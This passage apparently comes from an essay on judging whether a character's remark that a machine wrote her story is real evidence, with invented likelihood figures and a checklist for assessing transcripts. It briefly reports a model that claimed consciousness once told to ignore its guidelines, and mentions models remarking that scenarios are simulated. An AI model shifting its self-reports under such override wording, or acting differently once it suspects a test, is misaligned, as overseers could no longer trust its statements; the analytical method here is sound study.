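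The test is hard to apply to a claim of consciousness, because nobody can identify the state except through reports about it. It is much easier to apply to a loop, because an experimenter can see the loop on the page and delete it. Suppose, using invented rates, that the landlady suspects a machine in 4% of continuations after a real loop and in 1% after a human writer's refrain. Her remark is then 4 to 1 evidence for a loop over a refrain, however bad her argument. If both rates were 4%, she would be responding to repetition, and her remark would not help tell a loop from a refrain.

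In *AI pulls back the curtain*, Nadeau argues that false alarms, misses and easy cases don't debunk models' unprompted remarks that a scenario is simulated. That is right as long as false alarms are rarer than hits, but their rate still matters because each one lowers the ratio of hits to false alarms.

The second objection is that the remark may be right by luck. Any character who says that a language model is supplying her words is right if a model is predicting that line, even if a person wrote every earlier chapter. Her being right is therefore no evidence that she had good grounds. The answers of Šekrst's post-trained model show the same problem. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. Whichever answer is correct, the model gave it because of the wording of the question.

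Training can also make a true statement habitual. The phrase "as an AI language model" doesn't occur in the 383 billion tokens of Pythia's training text, but it occurs about 2,700 times per billion tokens in the example dialogues used to fine-tune OLMo 2. A chatbot that uses the phrase is telling the truth, but it learned to do so from examples people chose and may use the phrase without anything in a particular story prompting it.

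Luck and evidence can both contribute to the same remark. If the landlady suspects a machine in 0.5% of continuations with the loop and 0.2% without it (these figures are also invented), and the loop never prevents a remark, then 40% of her remarks with the loop would have occurred without it. Any single remark therefore has a 60% chance of having depended on the loop, and rereading the transcript can't show whether it did.

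### Judging a transcript

Someone with a transcript to judge can work through these steps.

1. Find out which model wrote it, with what settings and prompt, what a human edited, and how many continuations someone read before choosing this one. Without that last number, the transcript shows that the remark can occur and nothing about how often.
2. Cut the text at the character's line. Later signs can't have prompted it, and neither can earlier chapters that were no longer in the model's context.
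3. Read the prompt for any mention of machines, simulations or authors. If there is one, the remark may need no other explanation.
4. List the signs that are present, and also the ones you looked for and didn't find. A list of hits alone always favours the machine.
5. For each sign, think of the best human explanation, such as a refrain, a dream plot or a tired author, and include it when you estimate the ratio.
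6. Start with the strongest sign. For each further sign, ask how common it would be in human stories that already have the earlier ones.
7. Repeat the calculation with starting odds ten times higher and ten times lower. If the verdict changes, give the range.
8. Write down exactly what the character claims, and judge that claim.
9. If you can run the model, remove the strongest sign, sample a few hundred continuations with it and without it, and keep them all.

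The most common mistake is to treat the remark as another sign that a machine wrote the story, when human metafiction writers write such remarks far more often. Another is to count one fault twice under different names. A Victorian lady with a phone is an anachronism and contradicts the setting, but that is only one piece of evidence.

People also tend to believe the reason a character gives. If the landlady says she knows from the smell of salt, the loop may still have prompted her. We can test this by deleting the salt and the loop in turn. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a remark because its details are wrong, as they were in GPT-3's line about GPT-2.
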